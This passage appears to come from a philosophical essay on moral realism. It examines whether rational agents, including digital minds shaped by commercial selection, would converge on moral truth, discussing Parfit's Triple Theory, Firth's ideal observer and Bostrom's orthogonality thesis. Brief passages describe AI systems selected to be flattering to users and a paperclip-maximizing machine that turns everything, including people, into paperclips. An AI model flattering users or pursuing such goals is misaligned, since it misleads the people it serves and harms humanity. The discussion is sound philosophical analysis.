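His account fits the last row of the table. Hunter-gatherers on different continents didn't copy their morality from each other, but none of them wanted to be bullied, and that would have pushed them toward the same rules anyway. So we can't tell from their agreement whether the rules are also objectively right.

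Cofnas claims only to have shown that anti-realists can expect agreement too, not to have refuted realism. How much support realism loses depends on how good his explanation of the liberal trend is. If it were as good as Huemer's, the trend would leave the odds on realism roughly where they were. It seems good enough to take away most of the support the trend gives realism, though parts of it, especially the claim that safer societies become more empathetic, need better evidence.

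### Could self-interest lead to moral truth?

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees that the explanation works against realists who think moral facts are independent of what people want. But he thinks it supports what he calls Enlightened Self-Interest Realism, the view that moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own aims, whatever those are. If liberal rules serve nearly everyone in the long run, the process Cofnas describes leads people who follow their interests toward moral truths.

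The oppressed plainly gain from liberal rules. Arvan thinks their oppressors usually do too, because people who are treated badly eventually revolt or find other ways to make their oppressors worse off. The #MeToo movement, for instance, gave powerful men a new reason to treat women better.

This would explain agreement neatly, but it isn't realism as we have defined it, because it makes moral truth depend on people's aims. Arvan accepts that and uses a broader definition. The view also has trouble with people who escape the consequences of wrongdoing. Many slaveholders died rich and unpunished, so it is hard to see how freeing their slaves would have served their interests. If the Martian can hurt Ruth without risking retaliation, he may have no self-interested reason to stop. Humans might converge on liberal rules because they are roughly equal in power and need one another, but that gives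 no reason to expect every rational agent to accept them.

### Parfit's Triple Theory

Derek Parfit predicted that people would agree in ideal conditions. He also argued, in the first volume of *On What Matters*, that the best versions of three rival moral theories already agree about which acts are wrong. He called their combination the Triple Theory.

Each theory had to change first. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, explains how.

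Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on maxims (the policies behind your acts) that you could will to be universal laws. One problem is that a rich, healthy person might be happy to live in a world where nobody helps anyone. Parfit therefore asks what *everyone* could will, not just the person acting. In his version, everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.

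Parfit thinks that what you can rationally will depends on your reasons. You have reasons to care about yourself, about people close to you and about everyone impartially. He doesn't count an act's wrongness as a reason, since the test is supposed to tell us which acts are wrong.

Kantians give up quite a lot in Parfit's version of their view. On a common reading, Kant begins with what a rational will can choose and derives our reasons from that, whereas Parfit begins with our reasons. Thomas Scanlon, who commented on Parfit's *On What Matters*, doubted that this version was Kantian at all.

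Scanlon's own theory is contractualism. He thinks an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. He allows people to object to a principle only because of what it would do to a single person, not because of its combined effect on many. In his best-known example, a worker at a television station is trapped and in terrible pain, and we can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we must free him, because no single viewer would lose nearly as much as the worker would. If contractualists follow Parfit in dropping the rule against adding, they lose their simplest explanation of why the viewers' small losses can't outweigh the worker's pain, however many viewers there are.

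Rule consequentialists, who think that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would make things go best, have to change their view least. Parfit only insists that they choose the rules that would be best for everyone to *accept*, rather than the rules that would be best if everyone obeyed them perfectly. These can differ because strict or complicated rules are hard to teach, and people who accept them still sometimes break them.

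Parfit then connects the three:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. (This is the revised Kantian theory.)
2. Everyone could rationally will the principles that would make things go best. When you choose principles for everybody, for all time, so much is at stake for other people that you have enough reason to choose the best ones, even if they are bad for you.
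3. There are no other principles that everyone could rationally will.
4. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best, as rule consequentialists think.
5. These are also the only principles that nobody could reasonably reject, as contractualists require.

Suppose Ruth has promised to help a friend move house, but could do slightly more good by helping a stranger instead. Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results, think she should break her promise. Parfit left their theory out of the Triple Theory, although it had dominated his earlier book. She should keep her promise on the three theories he included, because things go better if people accept a rule against breaking promises for small gains, everyone could will that rule, and nobody could reasonably reject it. Parfit compares the defenders of these three theories to people climbing the same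 mountain from different sides.

Critics have attacked nearly every step. They ask, for instance, why Ruth should have enough reason to choose a principle that would cost her child's life just because it would save many strangers. But even if every step is right, it isn't clear what the agreement would show.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

In *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, Marius Baumann accepts that the three theories agree about which acts are wrong, but objects that they still disagree about *why*. A rule consequentialist thinks it is wrong for Ruth to break her promise because things go worse if people accept rules that allow it, while a Kantian thinks it is wrong because not everyone could will such a rule. Moral theories are supposed to explain our duties as well as list them, so a large part of the disagreement remains.

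He compares this with an old problem in the philosophy of science. Two theories can fit all the same observations but disagree about what we can't observe, as the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics do. Some philosophers take this as a reason to doubt that we can learn about the unobservable world from science. If moral theories agree about which acts are wrong but disagree about why, we might have similar reason to doubt that we can know why anything is wrong. Parfit seems to think that the three theories agree about every possible act, not just the ones people actually face. In that case, we couldn't use a thought experiment to find out which explanation is correct.

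This doesn't threaten the claim that some acts are really wrong. But Parfit thought we could know moral truths, so he would have to either accept that we might be unable to know some of the deepest ones or find another way to choose between theories. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. A realist could do the same in ethics, but she would need a reason to think the simpler moral theory is more likely to be true.

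Parfit could instead say that there is now only one theory, on which an act is wrong just when it fails all three tests. That removes the rival explanations, but it doesn't reconcile the people who hold them. A Kantian thinks that acts are wrong fundamentally because of what everyone could will. If she accepts that this is only one part of a larger test, she has changed her mind.

### Indifference World

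Parfit thinks all three theories share the principle that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal *acceptance* would make things go best. Nebel (2012) objects to this principle in *Guest Post*. He imagines Indifference World, where people have moral beliefs that never affect what they do. Some people there are kind, but only because they fear punishment or expect to gain from being kind.

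In that world, it makes no difference which principles people accept, because they would behave the same way regardless. So either no principles are best, and nobody ought to follow any, or all principles are equally good, and everyone ought to follow all of them, including the ones that require murder and the ones that forbid it. Neither result is believable. The case matters because Parfit thinks fundamental moral truths hold in every possible world.

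Parfit can't give the easiest reply, which is that Indifference World is impossible because nobody really believes an act is wrong unless they are at least somewhat motivated not to do it. He accepted that if moral beliefs necessarily motivated people, there would be a sound argument that they aren't really beliefs, and he would then have to give up his realism.

A commenter on the post suggests that some principles might be harder to understand than others, so accepting different principles could still have different effects in Indifference World. This breaks the tie, but absurdly, since whether murder is wrong shouldn't depend on which principles are easiest to think about. Another suggestion is worse for Parfit. If people always did the opposite of what they thought they should, the best principle to accept would be "do whatever makes things go worst".

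Nebel proposes asking which principles would make things go best if everyone *followed* them. People in Indifference World should then follow the same principles as we should, even if they never do. But this loses the advantage Hooker describes, which is that we take into account how hard rules are to teach and how often people break them. Nebel also believes that act consequentialism would then be the best principle to follow, so repairing the Triple Theory this way might lead back to the theory Parfit left out.

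Indifference World is far-fetched, but Parfit can't ignore it, because he wanted truths that would hold for any rational beings, not just moral principles for creatures like us.

### Three theories and one set of intuitions

The most important objection comes from the independence rule. Like many other philosophers, Parfit tested moral theories by reflective equilibrium. Hooker points out that if we revise each theory until it fits our intuitions about which acts are wrong, it isn't surprising that the revised theories agree. Their agreement isn't independent, just as the judges' agreement wasn't when they copied from the same book.

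He also thinks Parfit could have added more theories. Common-sense morality contains the same duties not to lie, steal or break promises, which would make a Quadruple Theory, and the best version of virtue ethics might make a Quintuple Theory. In his third volume, Parfit found that act consequentialism comes closer to the others if we count breaking a promise as bad in itself. But agreement among five theories is no better evidence than agreement among three if the same intuitions shaped all of them.

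Parfit also relied on his own views about reasons, such as how much weight impartial reasons have, and Kantians and contractualists needn't share them. According to Baumann, members of all three traditions complained that Parfit had misdescribed their views, and that he got the theories to agree only by favouring one of the other traditions. Parfit said openly that he wanted the best version of each theory rather than the most faithful one. This is a good way to look for the truth, but it means that one person decided, by his own standards, which version was best.

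The agreement would be stronger evidence for moral realism if Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists had each revised their theories by their own standards and then found that they agreed. To some extent this has happened. Rule consequentialists had been developing their theory since the 1930s without aiming to agree with Kantians, but they too were trying to fit common intuitions about promises and killing.

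Parfit could answer, correctly, that scientists also fit their theories to the same observations, and nobody says this makes their agreement worthless. But scientists have other reasons to trust their observations. If we had similar reasons to trust our moral intuitions, we could learn something about morality from three theories that fit them. Without such reasons, the Triple Theory mostly shows that three groups of philosophers began with similar intuitions and had theories flexible enough to fit them.

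## If rational agents agreed on moral truth, would they want the same things?

Suppose that, despite all these difficulties, Ruth and the Martian come to accept the same true moral theory. The entailment claim is only about beliefs, so it doesn't imply that their agreement would also end conflict, as people who hope for moral agreement often hope it would. Whether agents with the same moral beliefs would pursue the same things depends on what the moral truths are and on whether believing them changes what anyone wants.

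### Common aims and personal aims

Some reasons give everyone the same aim. If a child is starving, anyone who can help has a reason to feed that child. Other reasons refer back to the person who has them. Ruth has a special reason to feed *her* child, and the Martian has one to feed *his*. Thomas Nagel drew this distinction, and Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called the first kind *agent-neutral* and the second *agent-relative*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for action* (2011), philosophers have drawn the distinction in several incompatible ways. Parfit's version, which sorts moral theories by whether they give everyone the same aims, is the one that matters for conflict.

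Promises usually give agent-relative reasons. If Ruth has promised to visit a friend, she has a reason to go that nobody else has. An agent-neutral view would be that broken promises are bad and we should all try to make them rarer. The two views conflict if Ruth could get two strangers to keep their promises by breaking her own. On the agent-neutral view she should break her promise, but most people think she should keep it.

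Common-sense morality contains many duties of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* (2002) lists friends, relatives, colleagues and fellow citizens among those we seem to owe more than we owe people in general. An agent-neutral theory can also value parental care, by giving everyone the aim that children are cared for by their own parents. But then Ruth ought to neglect her child if this would enable two other parents to care for theirs.

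Ethical egoism, the view that each of us ought to do whatever is best for ourselves, is the extreme case of an agent-relative theory. Parfit says that on the similar theory about rationality, one person can have a reason to do what another has a reason to undo. Moral realism is compatible with ethical egoism, which could be true whatever anyone thinks of it. If egoism were true and every rational agent came to accept it, they would agree completely about morality but still have as much to fight over as before.

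### One cake, two slices

Sobel examined Smith's claim that reasons require shared desires and found that people can "converge" in several ways. They can agree about what each person has reason to do, want the same state of the world, or each want the same kind of thing for themselves.

Suppose Ruth and the Martian have a cake cut into a larger and a smaller slice. If they both want Ruth to have the larger one, they want the same state of the world and have nothing to quarrel about. If each wants the larger slice for themselves, their desires also match in a way, but this match is why they quarrel. Kant mocked this kind of harmony by quoting King Francis I, who supposedly said that he wanted the same thing his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan.

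Ruth and the Martian could agree about each other's reasons and still compete for the larger slice of cake. They might correctly agree that each has a reason to take it, since each would enjoy it. Sobel notes that this kind of agreement is compatible with fully rational agents having "arbitrarily divergent" desires.

If the entailment claim is true, Ruth and the Martian would agree about what each of them morally ought to do. Suppose they also wanted to do it. If the moral truths were agent-neutral, they would want the same state of the world. If the truths were agent-relative, each would want the same kind of thing for their own child or country, which is the kind of match Smith had in mind. Sobel's simplest example of what Smith requires is a world where all fully rational agents desire only their own pleasure, so convergence in desires might not bring harmony.

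Morality also leaves some of our aims open. Sobel borrows Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, so that is a matter of taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be. A man might also have a personal ideal, such as dressing well even if he stops caring about clothes, without thinking that badly dressed people are immoral or irrational. Sobel argues that the full convergence Smith describes would have to cover these ideals as well as morality. People who agree only about morality could still live by different ideals, so one might want a valley for a monastery and another might want it for a vineyard.

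### Two parents who accept the same theory

Personal aims can also leave everyone worse off by their own standards. In one of Parfit's cases, two parents can't communicate, and neither's choice affects the other's. Each can either give their own child a benefit or give the other's child a somewhat larger one. Suppose the parents are Ruth and the Martian, and the two benefits are 3 and 5. Suppose also that both accept a true theory on which parents ought to do what is best for their own children.

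| | The Martian helps his own child | The Martian helps Ruth's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth helps her own child** | Each child gets 3 | Ruth's child gets 8, the Martian's gets 0 |
| **Ruth helps the Martian's child** | Ruth's child gets 0, the Martian's gets 8 | Each child gets 5 |

If the Martian helps his own child, Ruth's child gets 3 if she helps her own child and nothing if she helps his. If he helps her child, her child gets 8 if she helps her own and 5 if she helps his. Either way, her child gets 3 more if she helps her own. The same is true for him, so both help their own children and each child gets 3. If both had disobeyed their theory and helped the other's child, each child would have got 5.

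The parents end up with the worse result because they both correctly apply the same theory. Neither is ignorant, selfish or confused, and they have no moral disagreement.

Someone might object that parents should care for their children themselves, not just see that they do well. Parfit therefore describes another version, in which each parent can either enable themselves to give their own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a larger one. If both choose the first option, each can do less for their own child than if both had chosen the second.

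He thinks that cases with only two parents are rare but cases with many people are common. If fishermen who need to feed their families all catch as much as they can, fish stocks decline and all their children eat less. Governments that put their own citizens first can similarly leave all their citizens worse off.

The problem also arises outside special relationships. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, discusses a case by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau. Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless treated. Each has a drug that would prevent one killing if they took it themselves and two if they gave it to the other. If each ought to minimise the killings that *they* commit, each should take their own drug. If both do, each will kill two children, whereas each would kill only one if they treated each other.

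### Should we revise common-sense morality?

An agent-neutral theory avoids these results. If Ruth and the Martian both aimed to do the most good for children, whoever their parents were, each would choose the benefit of 5. Parfit uses the parents' case to argue that common-sense morality needs revising, at least in such cases.

Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person's own aims are certain to be worse achieved than if nobody had. He doesn't think this refutes the theory that it is rational to pursue your own interests, because that theory only claims to guide individuals. But he thinks a morality has to work when we all follow it, because it answers the question "How should we all act?"

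Ruth's own aim is that *her* child does well, and a benefit of 3 serves that aim less well than one of 5, so Parfit isn't assuming that everyone's children matter equally. He also points out that if the parents could talk, common-sense morality would require each to promise to help the other's child on condition that the other did the same, since this would be the best thing they could do for their own children.

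Under his revision, when following common-sense morality would be self-defeating, we should all ideally do what better achieves everyone's aims. If some people won't, each of us should still do it as long as enough others will.

Suppose ten parents with one child each can either give their own child a benefit of 3 or pay into a fund that gives all ten children 0.5 each. If nobody pays, each child gets 3, and if everybody pays, each gets 5. At least seven parents must pay for the contributors' children to do better than if nobody had, since six payments give those children only 3 and seven give them 3.5. But if seven pay, any one of them could pull out and raise her own child's benefit from 3.5 to 6, which is why Parfit thinks we need a moral principle here and can't rely on parents' love.

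One worry is that this revision was added just to deal with the awkward cases. Hammerton replies that common-sense morality is already a complicated set of principles, so adding one more isn't a serious problem. He also cites Parfit's deeper justification, that we often wrongly consider only the effects of each person's act and ignore the combined effects of what people do.

Several philosophers have defended special ties by arguing that common-sense morality already contains rules or assumptions that stop it from defeating itself. According to Hammerton, Parfit made a significant concession to these critics in 1986. If the critics are right, Ruth and the Martian would already believe they should cooperate, and the theory they followed in the example was a crude version of common-sense morality.

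A realist could also question whether a true morality has to work well when everyone follows it. This requirement is easy to accept if morality is something we make or would agree to, but less obvious if moral truths are independent of us, since they might then be inconvenient. Elsewhere in the book, Parfit says we may hope that the best moral theory isn't unrealistically demanding, but that on several views about morality we can't assume this. A defender of special ties could likewise say that we may hope morality is collectively successful, but that on those views we can't assume it.

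In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) doubts that cooperation has value in itself. He suggests that morality might be more about individuals pursuing worthwhile goals than about rules for a group. On his view, we can criticise selfish people for caring about too little without saying that they have failed to cooperate.

Even if we accept Parfit's revision, special ties keep most of their force. Suppose Ruth can give her own child a benefit of 3 or the Martian's child a benefit of 5, and the Martian can do nothing for her child. Cooperating wouldn't benefit both parents, so the revision doesn't apply and Ruth may still help her own child. A fully agent-neutral theory would require her to help the Martian's child. Parfit admits that his argument doesn't establish such a theory, because some people's own aims would be worse achieved if everyone became impartial.

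Parfit also thinks that parents should go on loving their children even when this leads to a worse outcome. If you and a stranger each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's, love may make it impossible for either of you to choose the three, so that two children survive instead of six. He says elsewhere that a mother acts wrongly from an impartial point of view if she gives her own child a small benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one, but that she is blameless because it would be wrong for her to lose such love. Chappell agrees that her motive aims at something good, but thinks that anyone who says she made no moral mistake may have to give up impartiality.

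The case for revising common-sense morality seems strong where everyone's children would gain, but it is much weaker where one parent's child would lose, as happens in many conflicts.

### Believing without wanting

So far we have assumed that Ruth and the Martian do what they believe they ought to do. Whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves is a further question.

*Internalists* think moral beliefs always bring some motivation, so they would say Indifference World is impossible. On Smith's milder version, anyone who has the belief without the motivation is practically irrational. *Externalists*, such as David Brink, think motivation also requires a separate desire, such as wanting to be good.

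If externalists are right, Ruth might convince the Martian that his sport is wrong without weakening his desire to continue. If internalists are right, he would want to stop at least a little, but he might want to continue much more than he wants to stop, as smokers often do. Internalism also makes agreement harder to reach. If Caligula can't believe that torture is wrong without being moved to stop, nobody can convince him that it is wrong without changing what he wants.

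Chappell borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky that shows how much depends on motivation. A human who wants to save lives faces an alien who wants only to save paperclips, and each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they save two billion lives and two paperclips. If both defect, they save one billion lives and one paperclip. But whatever the alien does, the human saves an extra billion lives and two fewer paperclips by defecting, and Chappell thinks a benevolent person should do so. If the alien became convinced that lives matter and paperclips don't, and its desires changed to match, the two would have no conflict left. If it still wanted only paperclips, the human would face the same choice as before, even though they now agreed about morality.

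### What agreement would do for peace

Agreement on moral truth would end conflicts over who is right. People have fought over whether heretics deserve punishment and whether one race may rule another, and agents who agreed on those questions would have no reason to fight over them. If the true theory forbids unprovoked attacks, all sides would also know when one of them had broken that rule. A government might find it easier to negotiate with a rival it believed was doing its duty to its own citizens than with one it thought was wicked.

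Two governments could still share every moral belief and go to war over a river that can't supply both countries. Both might think that each government ought to secure water for its own people. They could avoid war if the moral truths they agreed on included a fair way to divide the river. If the truths were agent-neutral, both governments would want the water to go wherever it did the most good, and they would only need to find out where that was.

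Even agents with the same aim can fail to achieve it. In another of Parfit's cases, two people who both want the best outcome get only the third-best, because neither can improve on it unless the other also acts differently. They can solve this by talking to each other.

Under Parfit's revision of common-sense morality, Ruth should help the Martian's child if she expects him to help hers, and he should help hers if he expects her to help his. If each expects the other to put their own child first, neither has to cooperate. They could therefore both accept the revised theory, follow it perfectly, and still leave each child with 3 instead of 5. Unlike moral agreement, a binding agreement would give each of them a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

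## Would digital minds shaped by selection meet the conditions for moral agreement?

The agents considered so far have been humans and imaginary Martians. Digital minds, which run on computers, could provide a real test of whether rational agents would agree. Some would be trained AI systems, and others might be copies of human brains. Unlike Ruth, a digital mind could have a thousand identical copies within hours. If owners kept copying the minds that did well in business and deleted the rest, the survivors would have whatever knowledge and values helped them compete. The entailment claim covers these minds too, so it matters which of the conditions for agreement they would meet.

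### Firth's ideal observer

The most detailed list of conditions comes from the American philosopher Roderick Firth. In 1952, he proposed that an act is wrong if any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way, roughly by disapproving. A page on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, gives his six requirements. An ideal observer:

- knows every non-moral fact
- is *omnipercipient*, meaning that it can vividly imagine any experience, including what an act is like for everyone it affects
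- is disinterested, so it has no stake in the outcome and no favourites
- is dispassionate, so jealousy or love for a particular person doesn't sway it
- is consistent
- is normal in all other respects

Firth left knowledge of moral facts off his list of the ideal observer's traits to avoid arguing in a circle, but the list is still very demanding. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's comment that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God". Kawall notes that Richard Hare called a similar judge the "archangel".

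Firth's theory isn't moral realism as we have defined it, because it makes wrongness depend on how observers would react. But a realist can use the ideal observer as a test and say that the observer disapproves of cruelty because cruelty is wrong.

In using the word "any" in his definition, Firth assumes that all ideal observers would react alike. Richard Brandt, who did the fieldwork with the Hopi, doubted this in 1955. An observer who grew up among the Hopi might not mind how the children treated the birds, while one who grew up elsewhere might be appalled, and both might meet all of Firth's requirements. Firth's theory would then imply that what the children did was neither right nor wrong. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, suggested in 1984 that if ideal observers would agree about only some moral issues, the theory supports a view somewhere between objectivism and relativism.

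### Can anyone know what every life is like?

In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a different problem while criticising the theory that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed. To be fully informed, you would need to know what each of your possible lives would be like from the inside, and they doubted that one person could know this.

Sobel's example is an Amish woman who doesn't know what other options society offers her. An adviser who knows all those options can't find out what her life is like by living it, because the adviser's knowledge would change the experience. The order of experiences matters too, since poverty probably feels different to someone who has already been rich. Rosati added that appreciating a life can require a particular character, and nobody can have every character at once. Someone who vividly remembers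 a hundred betrayals, for example, can't know what it is like to trust everyone.

The difficulty is worse for Firth's observer, who has to imagine everyone's experiences and not just one person's possible lives.

Digital minds could avoid part of the difficulty of comparing lives by experiencing them. A mind could make a thousand copies of itself, and each could live a different life without knowing about the others, so the order of the lives wouldn't matter. But one mind would still have to compare them. If it only read the copies' reports, it wouldn't know what the lives were like from the inside. If it took on all their memories, the memory of trusting everyone would be alongside memories of betrayal and would no longer feel the same.

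A defender of the entailment claim can reply that agents don't need perfect knowledge of every experience to agree that cruelty is wrong. That seems right, but the reply helps less with harder questions, such as whether a life of quiet contentment is better than one of struggle and achievement. An agent's answer to those may depend on which life it can imagine more clearly.

### What competition would do to each requirement

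Suppose a company rents out digital minds. Every month, it makes more copies of the minds that earn the most and deletes those that cost more to run than they earn. At first, half of the minds sometimes stop to consider whether their work is right. This takes time, so each month they leave 95 copies for every 100 the others leave. The reflective minds make up 35% of the total after one year, about 4% after five years, and less than 1% after 100 months.

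Competition can make moral reflection rarer among digital minds even if nobody disapproves of it, as long as reflection costs a little and earns nothing. If customers trusted reflective minds more and paid extra for them, those minds could become more common instead. But competition would then reward whatever kind of reflection customers liked, which might not be the kind that leads to true moral beliefs.

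Besides enough time to reflect, the minds would need to meet Firth's requirements. Competition would help with some of these and hinder others.

**Knowledge.** A digital mind that trades cocoa will learn a lot about weather and shipping, and perhaps nothing about the children who pick the beans. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) makes a similar point about animals, whose eyesight picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores everything else. Some knowledge would even be a handicap, because a mind that learned its work was hurting people might refuse to continue, and its owner might replace it with a copy that hadn't found out.

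**Vivid imagination.** A negotiator does better if she can tell how an offer feels to the other side. But she only needs to predict the feeling, not be moved by it, and only in the people she bargains with. Competition gives a mind no reason to imagine the life of a chicken, because it never bargains with chickens.

**Disinterestedness** is the requirement that competition works against most directly, because a mind that gave its customers' rivals equal weight would lose its customers. Heylighen thinks natural selection makes organisms selfish because they have to compete for resources. He expects AI systems to be different, because people keep the ones that satisfy their users, which favours submissive and flattering systems. If he is right, digital minds might not be selfish, but they would still be biased in favour of their users. His argument also depends on humans doing the selecting.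 Minds that owned themselves and had to pay for their own computers would be in much the same position as organisms.

A trader who panics or holds grudges loses money, so competition might favour calm minds. Digital minds could easily be more dispassionate than humans. But if McDowell is right, a mind without compassion or shame could be blind to some moral facts.

**Consistency.** Inconsistent people lose money when others can exploit them, as a surgeon could exploit Parfit's man who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Competition should therefore make digital minds consistent about money. But it needn't make them consistent about ethics, because a mind that condemned its rivals' lies while telling its own might do very well.

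Digital minds could in principle be much better moral reasoners than we are. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) imagines a superintelligent system that records every step of its moral decisions, looks for inconsistencies and corrects its own biases, such as a preference for the status quo. Such systems seem possible, but how common they would be depends on whether anyone would pay to run them.

### What is a normal digital mind?

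Firth's last requirement is that the ideal observer be normal in other respects. He needs it because an observer could know everything, imagine everything and have no favourites, and still not care whether anyone suffers.

Firth presumably meant normal for a human being. If a normal digital mind is just a typical one, competition determines what is normal. After 100 months, the typical mind in the company's collection never asks whether its work is right. Even with full information and no bias, such a mind might approve of things that an idealised human would condemn.

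Lu describes a related problem with the word "natural", which many realists use to explain what moral properties are. For humans, natural facts include facts about hormones, beliefs and customs, but Lu suggests that for an AI system they might be facts about its data, its algorithms and the reward signals from its training. Philosophers who ground morality in human biology or psychology would have to specify whose nature they mean.

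Ideal conditions would undo much of what competition had done to digital minds by supplying the facts the minds had no use for, removing their favouritism and giving them time to think. But Firth's last requirement would leave each kind of mind otherwise normal. If humans and digital minds still disagreed under ideal conditions, the most likely reason would be that they had started with different dispositions, which was Brandt's worry.

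We could avoid the problem by removing the word "normal". Campbell (2018) defines moral value by the responses of a spectator who is informed, rational, benevolent and "otherwise minimal". A spectator with so few other traits needn't be human. But requiring benevolence excludes Caligula from the start, and we have no general reason to expect competition to make digital minds benevolent.

Ben-Moshe instead makes the observer more human. He draws on Adam Smith, who thought we learn to judge ourselves by seeing how other people react to us. We notice that these people are often biased or badly informed. Because we want to deserve praise and not just receive it, we imagine a fair and well-informed spectator instead. At first this spectator may share the prejudices of our society, so that slaveholders consider only how an act affects other slaveholders. But an impartial spectator has no reason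 to stop there, and Ben-Moshe argues that a universal one would consider everyone the act affects.

Digital minds might come to want praise, since their customers would be judging them all the time. But they might not come to want to *deserve* it, because a mind that gets excellent reviews has no commercial reason to wonder whether it has earned them.

### Why reflection might not bring people together

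Even minds with plenty of time and information might not come to agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to act on it. Whether or not moral realism is true, they think this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence" is unlikely even in reasonably good conditions, in which, for example, nobody has already made the most important decisions irreversible.

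They think that if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably seem weird or even alien to most people, because nothing guarantees that it is close to what people already want. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, people might choose not to learn the truth, just as some avoid hearing about their obligations to give to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate people, they might learn the truth and do nothing about it.

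This part of the argument is about motivation, so it doesn't count against the claim that realism entails agreement in belief. Moorhouse and MacAskill even say that people are more likely to end up with the same correct beliefs if realism is true. But the further the truth is from what we want, the less we can trust our intuitions about it, which makes Street's Darwinian dilemma harder for realists to answer.

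They also doubt that superintelligent advisers would solve the problem. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations of herself reflecting for millions of years. But people, like politicians, tend to choose advisers who help them carry out the views they already have. Even if you suspected that after countless years of reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests mattered more than a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

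If moral realism is false, people might still agree if idealised reflection would lead them all to the same views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this would require one objectively correct way of idealising people's views, and that anti-realists have little reason to believe there is one. If people instead reflect in whatever way they prefer, their conclusions depend on what they call "free parameters", questions that facts and consistency don't settle.

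Two people who both become classical utilitarians would think we should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. They could still disagree about what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. They could also differ in how they reflect, such as how much weight they give to a theory's simplicity and how far they let an argument take them from the views they began with.

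Two people who would probably agree about each question can still be unlikely to agree about all of them. If they had a 90% chance of agreeing about each of 20 questions, and their answers to each were independent of the others, they would have only about a 12% chance of agreeing about all 20.

Moorhouse and MacAskill need agreement to be this complete because they think only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. Most people who expect rational agents to agree have less precise agreement in mind. Two utilitarians who disagree about which kind of computer feels the most pleasure still agree that causing pain for amusement is wrong.

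Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible that there would be either very little convergence or convergence among many kinds of mind than that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, as many people expect. They think that what humans have in common is too vague to settle the free parameters. So if humans did agree, something outside us must have led us to, such as better arguments for the correct view, and this should work on aliens and AI systems too. Their reasoning seems good if every kind of mind can appreciate those arguments. But if only creatures with human feelings can recognize some moral facts, humans might still converge alone.

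### Reflection as a random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why moral agreement among people today might not last. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Similarly, people may agree only because they have done very little moral reflection so far.

They suggest that reflection may be at least partly a *random walk*, in which each step goes in a random direction. Suppose Ruth and a digital copy of her start with the same moral views, and each step of reflection moves each of them by one unit. Some steps cancel out, so after *n* steps each of them is typically √*n* units from the start. Because both have moved, they are typically √(2*n*) units apart, which is about 14 units after 100 steps and about 141 after 10,000.

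Now suppose there is a moral truth, and good arguments bring each of them a tenth of the way back toward it at every step. If a walker's average squared distance from the truth is *D*, then after one more step it is 0.81*D* + 1, because the arguments leave nine-tenths of the distance and the random movement adds 1 to the average square. *D* settles at about 5.3. The average squared distance between Ruth and her copy settles at twice that, so they typically stay about 3 units apart however long they go on.

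Their starting points hardly matter either. If Ruth had begun 100 units from the truth, only about half a unit of that distance would be left after 50 steps. So if reflection moves people toward the truth even slightly more than away from it, we should expect it to bring people who start with very different views close together, though not into perfect agreement.

But something other than truth might also pull people together. Suppose competition draws digital minds toward the views that bring the most success, that these views are 100 units from the truth, and that this pull is three times as strong as the pull of good arguments. The minds will settle around a point 75 units from the truth, where the two pulls balance (0.1 × 75 = 0.3 × 25). They will typically be less than 2 units apart, so they will agree more closely than Ruth and her copy do, while being badly wrong. Ideal conditions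 should remove this distorting pull, but an observer couldn't detect it from the minds' agreement alone.

The model leaves out a lot. Distances between moral views can't be measured, and people influence one another. People's views may also change less as they go on thinking. If every step were half as long as the one before, Ruth and her copy would typically never be more than about 1.6 units apart, even with no truth to bring them back. The random walk therefore suggests lasting disagreement only if people who keep reflecting keep finding considerations strong enough to change their minds, and Gloor has come to doubt that they will.

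### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the best-known reason for doubting that very intelligent machines would want what we want. As Heylighen states it, an agent of any intelligence could pursue any goal, however trivial or bizarre. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including us, into paperclips.

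The machine's aims, like Caligula's, don't by themselves make it a counterexample to the entailment claim. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A realist who thinks that substantive rationality excludes such goals can therefore accept Bostrom's thesis and say that the machine is intelligent but not fully rational.

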